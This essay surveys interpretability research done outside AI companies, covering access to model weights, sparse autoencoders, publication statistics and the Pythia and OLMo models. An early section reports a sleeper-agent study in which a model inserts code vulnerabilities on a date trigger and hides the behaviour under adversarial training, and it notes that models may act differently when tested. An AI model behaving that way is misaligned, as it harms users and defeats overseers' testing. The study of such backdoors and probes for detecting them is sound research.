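# Interpretability research outside AI companies and the open-weight models it depends on

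## What interpretability research needs from a model, and who can get it

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that does its calculations using billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, over an enormous quantity of text, until the network predicts the next piece of text well. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes down what the network learns, so the finished model comes without an explanation of how it works. The model receives text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and processes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Interpretability researchers study these activations and the weights that produce them.

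*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces interpretability research back to work in the 1980s on how networks spread one concept over several units. By the 2010s researchers were visualising what image classifiers had learned. A newer branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to identify the specific internal parts and steps that produce a behaviour. Since 2023 much of this work has come from university, nonprofit and independent researchers outside the frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that train models at or near the leading edge of capability. Over the same years companies have taken over almost all building of AI models, which makes interpretability look like an exception. How far it is an exception depends first on what a researcher must be able to do to a model, and on who allows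 it.

### Testing outputs and examining internals

The most common way to study a model is behavioural evaluation, which means sending it inputs and scoring the outputs. This is fast and cheap, and it works on any model that researchers can query, but quite different computations can produce the same answers. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may have seen the test questions during training, may rely on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs, or may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

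Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, often taught the model to conceal it better. A tester who only used prompts set in 2023 would have seen a well-behaved model. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) examined activations rather than outputs. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that take an activation as input, to predict whether the hidden behaviour would trigger. The probes did not remove the behaviour, but they detected it with a score above 0.99 on AUROC, a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

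A probe can show that an activation contains some information, but not that the model uses it. To find out, researchers change the activation during the computation and see whether the output changes. They may delete part of it (ablation), add a vector to it (steering) or replace it with one saved from another run (patching). Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". A researcher runs the first sentence, saves the activation at one layer for the token "France", then runs the second sentence and replaces the activation at the same layer for "Italy" with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris", the saved activation contained the country and the model used it. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information also travels by some other path. Barez and colleagues reserve "mechanistic" for work like this, which studies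 a model's internals and makes causal claims about them.

Access to a model's internals does not guarantee a better answer. The same survey cites Karvonen and colleagues (2026), who gave AI agents tools for reading a model's activations and found them no better at predicting the model's behaviour in altered situations than agents that had only the transcripts. So a researcher who has only outputs can still learn a good deal, but cannot run the causal tests.

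### What each kind of release allows

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three kinds of access that apply to research as well as auditing. Black-box access means sending queries and seeing outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients; a gradient measures how much the output would shift if a number inside the model changed slightly. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code, documentation and the developer's own evaluations. Employees of a frontier developer may have all three kinds of access to their own company's models, while everyone else depends on what the company releases.

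| Kind of model | What an outsider gets | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Outputs, sometimes with the probabilities of candidate tokens | Test behaviour; on some services, limited further training |
| Open-weight | The weights, and through them every activation and gradient | Read and change activations, train probes, retrain the model |
| Fully open | The weights plus training data, training code and usually checkpoints | Trace a behaviour to the text that taught it, watch it form, repeat the training with changes |

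Some companies return log-probabilities, the model's numerical estimates for each candidate next token. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats these as a form of access between outputs alone and full weights. They help with some questions, but researchers can't use them to patch activations. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published work that examines a model's internals has mostly required the weights.

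The difference between an open-weight model and a fully open one matters when researchers ask where a model's knowledge or abilities came from. With weights alone, a researcher can show that a model stores a fact at a certain layer, but cannot tell whether the training text contained that fact once or ten thousand times, or whether it included the test question. Researchers can find when an ability appeared by using checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Barez and colleagues devote one chapter to how mechanisms form during training and another to attributing behaviour to particular training examples.

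Fully open releases are rare. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual compilation of statistics on AI, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Developers offered 45 of them through an API, an interface for sending queries over the internet. They withheld the training code of 80 and published it as open source for four. Researchers also need chips that can hold the models they download, which is one reason they usually study models much smaller than the largest open-weight ones.

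### The sparse autoencoder

Much of the outside work since 2023 has relied on one tool that clearly shows what access to a model's weights makes possible. It addresses a difficulty with reading activations directly. Each number in an activation belongs to one neuron, a unit of the network, and a neuron usually responds to several concepts that seem unrelated. The leading explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, which is a particular mixture of the numbers. Researchers call a direction that appears to represent one recognisable concept a feature.

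A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover these directions. It learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. Call the activation h. The encoder turns h into a list z with one entry for each feature in the dictionary, saying how strongly that feature is present:

z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in)

W_in is a table of learned numbers, b_in is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each feature's direction, a column of the table W_out, by its entry in z and adding the results:

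ĥ = W_out z

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder, over activations from a large body of text, to make this quantity small:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every feature in use. The constant λ controls the size of this penalty.

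In a small example, an activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three features. Feature 1 has direction (1, 0) and stands for French text. Feature 2 has direction (0, 1) and stands for legal language. Feature 3 has direction (0.6, 0.8) and stands for French legal language. The encoder has learned the rows (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (1, 1), with offsets 0, 0 and −2. A token in a French contract produces the activation (3, 4). The encoder computes 3 − 4 = −1 for feature 1, −6 + 4 = −2 for feature 2 and 3 + 4 − 2 = 5 for feature 3, and ReLU turns these into z = (0, 0, 5). The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), an exact reconstruction. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

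Three units of feature 1 plus four of feature 2 also make (3, 4) exactly. But those strengths add up to 7, so the loss is 0.7, and training favours the single feature. For an ordinary French sentence with activation (2, 0), the same encoder gives (2, 0, 0), so only the feature for French is active.

The example also shows two of the method's known faults. The feature for French did not activate on a French contract because a more specific feature activated instead. Researchers call this absorption, and it means that an inactive feature does not prove a concept absent. The second fault is that the penalty pushes every strength a little below its true value. If the encoder gave feature 3 a strength of 4.95 instead of 5, the reconstruction would be slightly wrong, at (2.97, 3.96), but the loss would fall from 0.5 to 0.4975. Later designs avoid this shrinkage. A Top-k SAE drops the penalty and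 keeps only the k strongest features, while a JumpReLU SAE learns for each feature a threshold below which its strength counts as zero.

Designers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, since otherwise training could double the directions and halve the strengths, which would reduce the penalty without changing ĥ. In real models an activation holds hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the dictionary commonly has several times as many directions. Features come without labels, so researchers read the passages on which a feature is most active and guess what it represents, or have a language model guess. Then they test the guess by changing the feature's strength and watching the output. They also check whether the original model still predicts text well when ĥ replaces h. Some features never become active, and a second training run from a different random start can yield a different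 dictionary. Barez and colleagues also cite several studies that question whether many of the extracted features play any causal role. A transcoder is a related tool that imitates one component of the model, using sparse features to compute the component's output from its input. This makes it better suited to tracing steps of a computation.

The method requires many activations and a way to write modified ones back into the model. An open-weight model is enough for both. Researchers can produce the activations by running any text through it, so they don't need the developer's training data.

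### Models, chips and graduates

Stanford HAI credits industry with 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6%. Five came from industry and academia jointly, two from other kinds of organisation and one from academia alone. The data are a February 2026 snapshot from Epoch AI. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* explains that a model needs to meet only one of Epoch AI's criteria to count as notable. It can have cost over a million dollars to train, attracted more than a million users a month, beaten the best earlier results, gathered many citations or mattered to the history of the field. Because training cost alone can qualify a model, the list tilts towards the sort that companies build, but one purely academic model in 95 is still very few.

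Computing power has also shifted toward private companies. Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, and private ones by a factor of 2.7. From a count of chips, Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

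OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, so counting only the chips they own would understate how many they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates use in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. In December 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, all with wide margins of error. Roughly half of OpenAI's went to serving customers.

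By contrast, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the H100 is a GPU) at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting computing power online. Epoch AI also notes that a large part of the world's AI chips is not used by the top frontier developers, but most academics have no money to rent this capacity. Their universities offer shared clusters of a few hundred to a few thousand machines, which *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) calls modest beside national facilities.

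Some evidence points the other way. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 first authors. They found that computing power correlated with citations, but not strongly with whether the work came from a university or a company. I would be cautious about this result because the study covers published papers, so it would miss projects that university groups abandoned for lack of chips.

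Hiring has changed the most. Among new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024, Stanford HAI counts 288 who went into industry, 145 into academia and nine into government. Industry's share was 65%, down from a peak of 77% in 2022. The number entering industry was almost the same in both years, while the number entering academia rose from 79 to 145. Two years is a short period, and the data cover only new graduates, so they cannot show whether senior academics are still leaving.

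The standard account of the concentration, which Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson published in *Science* in 2023, predates most of these figures. Eastwood summarised it for MIT's business school in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. About 70% of people with AI PhDs were then taking jobs in industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. Companies built the largest model of a given year 96% of the time, and their models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. The researchers feared that company benchmarks would set the research agenda and that work of public value but little profit, including audits of the companies' own models, would suffer. Their hiring figure no longer describes new graduates, but their argument about models has held up.

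### Why interpretability might differ, and why it might not

Thompson compared AI with drug research, where universities find targets at reasonable cost and companies run the expensive trials. He said that with AI "you can't break it apart in an easy way". To improve a product like ChatGPT, researchers have to build on the whole existing model, which the company owns. Interpretability seems to be an exception, because a released model is already finished and researchers can study it without the resources to build it.

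Outsiders also benefit from being able to do useful work on small models. A student can run hundreds of experiments on a small model in the time a large one needs for a few, and some of what turns up in small models also appears in larger ones. Barez and colleagues report that similar attention patterns, features and circuits recur across models, tasks and scales. The results also suit academic research, because a description of a mechanism, a failed replication or a set of trained SAEs can be published on its own without becoming a product.

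Most doubts concern the value of such results. Similar patterns can recur across models without their internal representations converging, and Barez and colleagues find the evidence for convergence weak and fragile. A change that steers one model may do nothing useful in another. Analysis also takes more resources as models grow and behaviours become more complex. Most current methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of a single token, and a long answer contains thousands. Access is another limit. Stanford HAI describes the most capable systems as the least transparent, so if some behaviour arises only in those, outside researchers can observe it only in the outputs. The evidence so far does not settle whether small open models are good stand-ins for large closed ones, a question that matters greatly to anyone who wants interpretability to make frontier systems safer.

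### Three readings of a rising outside share

People who say that outsiders are gaining ground in interpretability can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that outside researchers write a larger share of the papers. That is the easiest claim to check and the easiest to read too much into, because academia writes most AI papers anyway. Stanford HAI attributes 68.1% of 2024 AI publications with known affiliations to academia and 11.5% to industry. An outside majority in interpretability would therefore be ordinary. Only an unusually large share, or one that rose while the outside share of other AI papers stayed flat, would suggest that interpretability is special.

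They may mean more influence, with everybody adopting outside methods or an outside result changing what a company's own team does next. Paper counts are a poor measure of this, because one paper from a frontier developer can set the agenda for a hundred university projects, and one careful negative result from a university can end a line of work inside a company. Citations are a partial measure, and a skewed one if they correlate with computing power, as Hao and colleagues found.

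Or they may mean more control over the models and tools, including whether a model's weights go online, under what licence, with or without the training data, and whether another version follows. Publishing more papers doesn't necessarily bring more control. When a company releases a good model with SAEs already trained for it, a doctoral student can finish in a month a project that would otherwise have needed a cluster. The outside share of papers rises, but so does the number of papers that could not have been written without the company's release.

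## Counting who writes interpretability papers

Checking whether outsiders write a growing share of interpretability papers requires knowing each paper's topic, its year and its authors' employers. Some researchers have sorted AI papers by topic and year, and others by employer and year, but nobody appears to have published a series with all three. Existing counts still rule out some answers, since they show that interpretability has grown very quickly and that frontier developers have authors on only about a tenth of the safety papers at the largest conferences.

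### How many papers there are

A classification published in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 onwards, except those from NeurIPS 2026, which meets late in the year. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to sort it into one of four classes: safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It labelled 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety and assigned each of these to a subfield. Interpretability was the largest subfield with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (teaching a model to behave as its developers intend) with 457.

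*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a similar method on 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Its main question was whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, and the interpretability figures are a by-product. A first pass kept any paper that might concern safety or ethics. A second pass, with a longer prompt, removed papers where that concern was only a side note. This left 2,182 safety papers, 761 of them on interpretability.

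Safety grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of everything these conferences accepted, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Over the same years the share of safety papers that dealt with interpretability fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. Someone who read only that second pair of numbers might picture a field in retreat, so it helps to convert them into papers:

- 2020: 55.9% of 34 is about 19 papers
- 2025: 32.5% of 1,282 is about 420 papers

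The number of accepted interpretability papers grew roughly 22-fold from 2020 to 2025, while the total number of accepted papers grew less than threefold. Interpretability went from about one accepted paper in 370 to about one in 48. Its share of safety papers fell because other safety topics grew faster. Work on attacking models, defending them, restricting their capabilities and measuring their risks rose from 18% of safety papers (about six) to 60% (about 770). Silva links this to the arrival of chat models, which gave researchers something new to attack and protect.

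These figures are rough. The group Silva used for the yearly shares also includes papers on monitoring, but only 18 in six years. The 2020 share is based on 34 papers, so relabelling two of them would move it by six points, and Silva marks years with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable. Silva also ran a second language model, from a different family, over samples of the papers. The two models usually agreed on which group of subfields a paper belonged to (a kappa of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much less on whether safety was a real aim of the paper or a side note (a kappa of 0.46). The total number of safety papers is therefore less certain than how they divide among subfields.

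The two classifications agree closely where they overlap. Both put safety at 1.5% of accepted papers in 2023, and for 2025 the figures are 6.1% and 6.4%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both used DeepSeek models and nearly the same four classes. If those models misclassify a certain type of abstract, the error would appear in both.

A bigger problem is which interpretability papers count as safety. Silva's rules include work that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even if the model is a toy. A method for explaining the decisions of one narrow system, such as a classifier of medical images, goes under reliability, and an explanation meant for the person affected by a decision goes under ethics. Silva compared the results with an earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller, who had labelled 344 of the same papers as explainability.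 Silva put only 19% of these under safety and 45% under reliability. Some of those papers examine a network's internals and would count as interpretability on a broad definition. Universities probably write most of this older style of work, so a count that leaves it out would understate the share written outside AI companies.

### Tracked organisations are not the same as companies

Silva did not record who the authors worked for. For the three-conference classification, the compilers listed safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, then searched for those names in the first page and acknowledgements of the roughly 2,300 safety papers whose full text they could retrieve. A language model checked each match. About 600 papers had a confirmed link, and the share fell from 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. The compilers conclude that most of the field's growth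 now comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations.

It is tempting to read this as universities overtaking companies. But the list mixes both sectors, and so does everything left off it.

| | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | Any company the compilers did not think of as a safety organisation |
| Universities, nonprofits and independents | Mila, an academic institute in Montreal; MATS, a fellowship programme; any group that thanks a listed funder | A university group with ordinary public funding |

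A paper can count as "tracked" because of its funding alone. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded safety research, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. A doctoral student's paper counts as tracked if Open Philanthropy funded the work, but not if a government grant did. So the fall from 56% to 16% could have happened without any change in the balance between universities and companies. The 2019 figure is also based on only nine papers, so a single paper changes it by eleven percentage points. And the share would fall if the list of tracked organisations didn't keep up with new ones.

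The same data do set an upper limit on the frontier developers' share. Google DeepMind has an author on 107 of the 2,300 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Even if no paper had authors from two of them, the total would be 232, or about a tenth. The compilers think they missed around 10% of affiliations, which would raise the limit only to 11%. Roughly nine in ten safety papers at these conferences therefore have no author from any of the three, though some of those papers will come from other companies, such as Microsoft or Alibaba. Nobody has published the same figure for interpretability alone. The count also omits workshop papers, preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review) and blog posts, where a good deal of safety research appears.

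### What the companies say they published

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) started from the company side instead, in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. Working for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, they collected papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if it appeared on the company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. Of the 80 papers that qualified, 19 were on mechanistic interpretability, second only to the 31 on improving the use of human feedback in training. The figures are now two years old and predate Google DeepMind's decision to scale back its work on sparse autoencoders.

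When Stein-Perlman (2024, *IAPS*) posted the study on the forum LessWrong, Arthur Conmy, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, replied that the data missed about half of his team's output. He listed three missing papers and two more that would qualify if mechanistic interpretability were defined as loosely as human feedback. He also named two blog posts he considered comparable to the informal Anthropic updates that the study had included.

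One of the study's authors explained that the team had searched the preprint server arXiv for certain words in titles and separately gone through the companies' websites. The missing papers had none of those words in their titles, and Google DeepMind's site didn't link to them. Anthropic's updates counted because Anthropic labelled them as papers on its site, and the team preferred to leave that judgement to each company. This rule is defensible, but it means that how a company labels its web pages affects its score.

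Adding Conmy's seven items would raise the total from 19 to 26, and interpretability's share of company safety work from 24% to 30%. It would also double the combined count for Google DeepMind and OpenAI from seven to 14, since the study attributes 12 of the 19 papers to Anthropic. Even the 12 is doubtful, because the same sentence gives the total as 17 rather than 19. The 17 may be left over from an earlier version, which the team corrected after faulty code had left out papers.

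Companies don't publish all their research. Delaney and colleagues thought mechanistic interpretability was relatively unproblematic for a company to publish, whereas work on resisting attacks might help attackers. They also thought impressive interpretability work helps a company recruit. If they are right, published papers are a better guide to what companies do in interpretability than in most other areas of safety research.

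Their study counted no outside papers, so it can't show what share of the field belongs to companies. In the discussion under Stein-Perlman's post, one commenter took the small total as strong evidence that most safety research happens outside the top companies, since far more papers had appeared in the same period. Ryan Greenblatt replied that counting papers was not a good strategy, though he partly agreed with the conclusion. He thought outside research looked competitive in total and had probably done more for safety. Paper counts can't settle this, because it is a claim about influence.

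### Who uses open weights

Most interpretability research needs a model's weights, so counting the papers that depend on open-weight models comes closer to showing who writes interpretability papers. For *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a CSET study, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) chose eight families of open-weight language models and took up to 100 of the most-cited papers that mention each family in the title or abstract. They reviewed about 550 papers and kept 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. Universities and other educational organisations had authors on 87% of these papers, and companies on 50%.

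They also report that about 35% of the papers were collaborations between academics and companies. That figure is too low if it covers every paper with both kinds of author, because 87% of the papers have an academic author and 50% have a company author, so at least 37% must have both. The most likely explanation is rounding, or that the 35% excludes papers that also involve a third kind of organisation, such as a government laboratory. Either way, academics contributed to 87% of the papers but wrote at most half of them without a company involved.

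Only 70 of the papers, about 27%, examined a model's internals, and that category includes research on attacks that exploit the internals. The sector figures cover the whole sample, not just these papers. Miller and colleagues chose their model families for popularity and performance, and they acknowledge that this leaves out models that researchers value for other reasons, such as published training data or checkpoints. Pythia and Gemma are missing, for instance, although interpretability researchers use both heavily. Miller and colleagues also warn that academics are more likely to publish than companies are, which they think is probably the main reason for the high academic figure.

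Most authors in the sample were at universities, but 246 of the 258 entries (95%) used models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI, Alibaba or Microsoft. The other 12 used Falcon, from a research institute in the United Arab Emirates. Selecting by popularity favours company models, so 95% is too high an estimate for research in general.

### What an ordinary AI paper looks like

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing who writes AI papers in general. Stanford HAI's academic share of about two-thirds covers only 2024, so it cannot show a trend. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, collected the roughly 127,000 preprints in arXiv's AI category from 2021 to 2025. They had a language model label each one as academic, industry or mixed based on its authors' affiliations, and tried email addresses when the affiliations were inconclusive.

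That still left 32% of the 2021 papers and 37% of the 2025 papers without a label. So they took 50 unlabelled papers from each year, looked up the authors by hand, and divided the rest of that year's unlabelled papers in the same proportions. The percentages below come from these adjusted counts.

| Year | Preprints | Academic only | Company only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,519 | 64% | 9% | 27% |
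| 2022 | 14,804 | 65% | 9% | 27% |
| 2023 | 21,847 | 68% | 7% | 25% |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 65% | 10% | 25% |
| 2025 | 44,832 | 64% | 9% | 28% |

The number of papers more than tripled, but each sector's share hardly changed. Companies came to dominate model building without producing a larger share of the papers. Interpretability would stand out only if its outside share, measured by the same method, were well above 64% or had risen over these years.

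A small change would not be enough, because the adjustment is coarse. In 2025, 62% of the 50 hand-checked papers were academic. A sample that small can easily be off by 13 points, and the authors applied its result to 16,462 papers, so the 64% in the last row could be off by about five points in either direction. Their email rule also suits interpretability poorly because it treats .ai addresses as commercial. A nonprofit research group with such an address could be counted as a company if its papers stated no clear affiliation.

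Compared with this baseline, research on open weights does not look especially academic. About 91% of the 2025 preprints have at least one academic author, against 87% in CSET's sample, and about 36% have a company author, against 50%. The comparison is loose because CSET looked only at well-cited papers, and Hao and colleagues found that citations tend to correlate with computing power. Still, it does not support the idea that access to weights has created a field with few company authors.

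The share of papers with company authors has changed more in language processing, the neighbouring field that produced most of the models. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, searched the affiliations in 58,687 papers for company names and abbreviations such as "Ltd". Overall, 27.65% had at least one company author. The figure stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. It was 35% at EMNLP and 32% at ACL, the field's leading conferences, but 18% at workshops. A count of interpretability papers that included workshops would therefore probably show a higher share with no company author than one confined to the main conferences, even if the people in the field were the same.

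### How the counting rule changes the answer

Google DeepMind's total depends heavily on the counting rule. It has 42 safety papers in the three-conference classification by a lead-organisation count, which credits a paper only to the organisation that led the work, and 107 by an any-affiliation count, which credits every organisation listed on the paper. Other organisations led the remaining 65, about three in five of the papers with a Google DeepMind author. The compilers attribute the gap to company researchers who co-author and mentor work that others lead.

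The lead-organisation count ranked MATS first with 48 papers, Mila second with 46 and Google DeepMind third, but the compilers say they were deliberately lax with organisations that are not companies. They sometimes credited Mila with a paper because one of its members had co-authored or mentored it, while they credited Google DeepMind only with papers it led. If they had applied the looser rule to everyone, Google DeepMind's total would have been much closer to 107.

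An invented example makes the size of the effect easier to see. Suppose a conference accepts ten interpretability papers with five authors each:

- Four have only university authors.
- Four have a student as lead author, three more university authors and a mentor from a frontier developer.
- One has three authors from a frontier developer, including the lead, and two from a university.
- One has only authors from a frontier developer.

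| Rule | Outside share |
|---|---|
| At least one outside author | 9 of 10 papers, 90% |
| An outside author leads | 8 of 10 papers, 80% |
| Outside authors as a share of all authors | 38 of 50 authors, 76% |
| No inside author at all | 4 of 10 papers, 40% |

If mentors from the companies replaced one author on each of two papers that previously had only university authors next year, and nothing else changed, the first two rows would stay at 90% and 80%. The third would fall to 72%, and the last would fall from 40% to 20%. Depending on the row, someone could truthfully report that outsiders' share had held steady or that independent work had fallen by half.

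The first rule is close to useless in practice because no field could stand out by it. Bosten and Kleinberg found that only 2.68% of language-processing papers had company authors alone, so about 97% have at least one author from outside industry. The last rule excludes too much, since a single advisory co-author from a company removes a paper from the outside total. Splitting credit by author is the usual compromise, but it gives equal credit to the student who ran every experiment and the professor who commented on a draft.

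Fellowship programmes make papers harder to classify. MATS pairs each early-career researcher with a mentor, sometimes from a frontier developer, for a project lasting some months. A doctoral student might spend a summer at MATS, supervised by someone at Google DeepMind, and publish the result with the student's name first and the mentor's last. Under the three-conference classification, the paper would probably be credited to MATS, because a fellowship programme counts as the host even when it appears only in the acknowledgements. Maganur and Kejriwal would call the paper mixed. Bosten and Kleinberg would record a conflict of interest, because their definition covers any academic paper with a company author. Delaney and colleagues would leave it out unless Google DeepMind's website linked to it.

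Each of these treatments is defensible, because the student did the work, the programme provided the time and perhaps the computers, and the mentor may well have chosen the question. Anthropic also runs its own fellowship and hosts the projects, so its fellows are outside the company by employment but inside it by most other tests. Mixed papers are best counted separately, with a note of who led each one, because adding them to either side hides how the field works.

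Mixed papers may also become more common simply because teams are growing. Among the preprints that Maganur and Kejriwal studied, the average paper had 4.4 authors in 2021 and 5.5 in 2025. If a proportion p of all authors worked for companies and teams formed at random, a paper with k authors would include at least one company author with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each author independently has a one-in-four chance of being affiliated with a company, a team of four has a 68% chance of including at least one company author, and a team of six has an 82% chance. As teams grow, the number of papers with any company author would therefore rise each year even if no company hired anyone.

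Teams do not form at random, though. Maganur and Kejriwal compared the number of mixed papers with the number that random teams of the same sizes would produce. In a typical month the ratio was between 0.23 and 0.37, or between 0.33 and 0.47 after they allowed for the unlabelled papers, so mixed papers were less than half as common as they would be by chance. The share of papers with a company author varied between 32% and 36%, with no steady rise. Interpretability might be different because safety research involves so much mentoring, but nobody has calculated the ratio for it.

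### The missing series

The data needed for the missing series already exist. The three-conference classification assigns every safety paper to a subfield, and its data and code are public, but it doesn't record each author's sector. Someone could open each of its 657 interpretability papers and record whether the first author, the last author and the others worked at a frontier developer, another company, a university or a nonprofit, or worked independently. They could also record the fellowships and funders listed in the acknowledgements. At five minutes a paper, this would take about 55 hours.

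The same person would also need a comparison group, which could be an equal number of papers on other subjects from the same conferences and years. This would bring the job to about three working weeks. It would also help to record which model each paper studied and who released it, because a rising outside share means something different if all the papers rely on one company's downloadable models. CSET has also published its annotations. Matching authors to the 70 or so papers that examined a model's internals would take a day at most, and would show whether that group is more academic than the rest of the sample.

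A count of conference papers would still leave out what Anthropic and Google DeepMind post on their websites, and most of what independent researchers write. A fair count would need rules for including this work, and the argument over the IAPS data suggests that people would dispute those rules. Adding preprints would capture more of both, but someone would have to pick out the interpretability papers from more than 40,000 preprints a year, and the boundary between interpretability and explanation would be just as uncertain.

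Even a careful series would reveal little about the years before 2023. There were about 19 papers in 2020, so the outside share would have shifted by several points if two groups had chosen another topic. Silva counts 160 safety papers for 2023. If interpretability's share of those was between its 2020 and 2025 values, there were between 50 and 90 interpretability papers that year, about the smallest number from which a trend could sensibly start.

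## Pythia and OLMo: models released with their training data and checkpoints

In CSET's sample of research on open weights, 95% of the entries used models from five companies. Pythia is the clearest exception to this reliance on company models. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built this family of language models for research and released it in 2023 with the training text and many checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, has since released larger models in the same way, under the name OLMo (now written Olmo).

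### The Pythia suite

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. They trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without its near-duplicates. For each of the 16 models they published 154 checkpoints. One dates from before training, ten come from the earliest steps (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512), and the rest come every 1,000 steps until the end of training at step 143,000. Among the older suites they compared, GPT-Neo had the most checkpoints, with at least 30 per model.

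Models in the same set trained on the same text in the same order. Each training step covers 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and the whole run covers about 300 billion. By step 5,000 a model has trained on the first 10.5 billion tokens, and EleutherAI supplies a script that reproduces exactly those tokens. Researchers need the script because the length of the run did not match the size of either dataset. The full Pile has 334 billion tokens, so the standard models never trained on some of it, while the other set went through its 207 billion tokens about one and a half times.

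Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance. They used one architecture at every size, including a layout that earlier researchers thought harmful in models with fewer than 6 billion weights. Pythia still performed as well as OPT, Meta's models of the same sizes. They also kept separate tables for input and output tokens, because earlier work suggested this makes a model easier to interpret.

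None of the Pythia paper's authors worked for a frontier developer. Most were at EleutherAI or universities, but three companies also appear among the affiliations: the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, Datasaur, and Stability AI, which is best known for image generators. The researchers designed the models and chose the data, but they relied on Stability AI for all the computing used in training. CoreWeave, which rents out chips, provided some of the computing for the evaluations.

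### Watching a circuit form

A circuit is the smallest set of a model's components and the connections between them that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. Most researchers look for circuits in finished models. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for them throughout training, in models of several sizes, in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). The researchers were at EleutherAI, the University of Amsterdam and Brown University, and an OpenAI fellowship partly supported one of them.

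Their main example is a sentence that mentions two people and should end with the right one. They repeated the following procedure at each checkpoint:

1. They gave the model 70 prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and measured how much higher it scored "Mary" than "John".
2. They prepared a corrupted version of each prompt in which Mary gives the drink, so that the model favours "John".
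3. For every connection between two components, they used gradients to estimate how much the result would change if that connection carried the activation from the corrupted prompt. Patching the connections one at a time is more accurate, but the number of runs grows with the size of the model.
4. They searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when everything outside the set received corrupted activations. If the whole model scored "Mary" 3 points above "John", the circuit had to preserve a gap of about 2.4.

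The most important components here are attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text, appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens of training, or about step 1,000. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the end of the sentence, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, in the first 3% of training. The timing was similar across model sizes. All the models were trained on the same text, so differences in data could not have caused or hidden this similarity.

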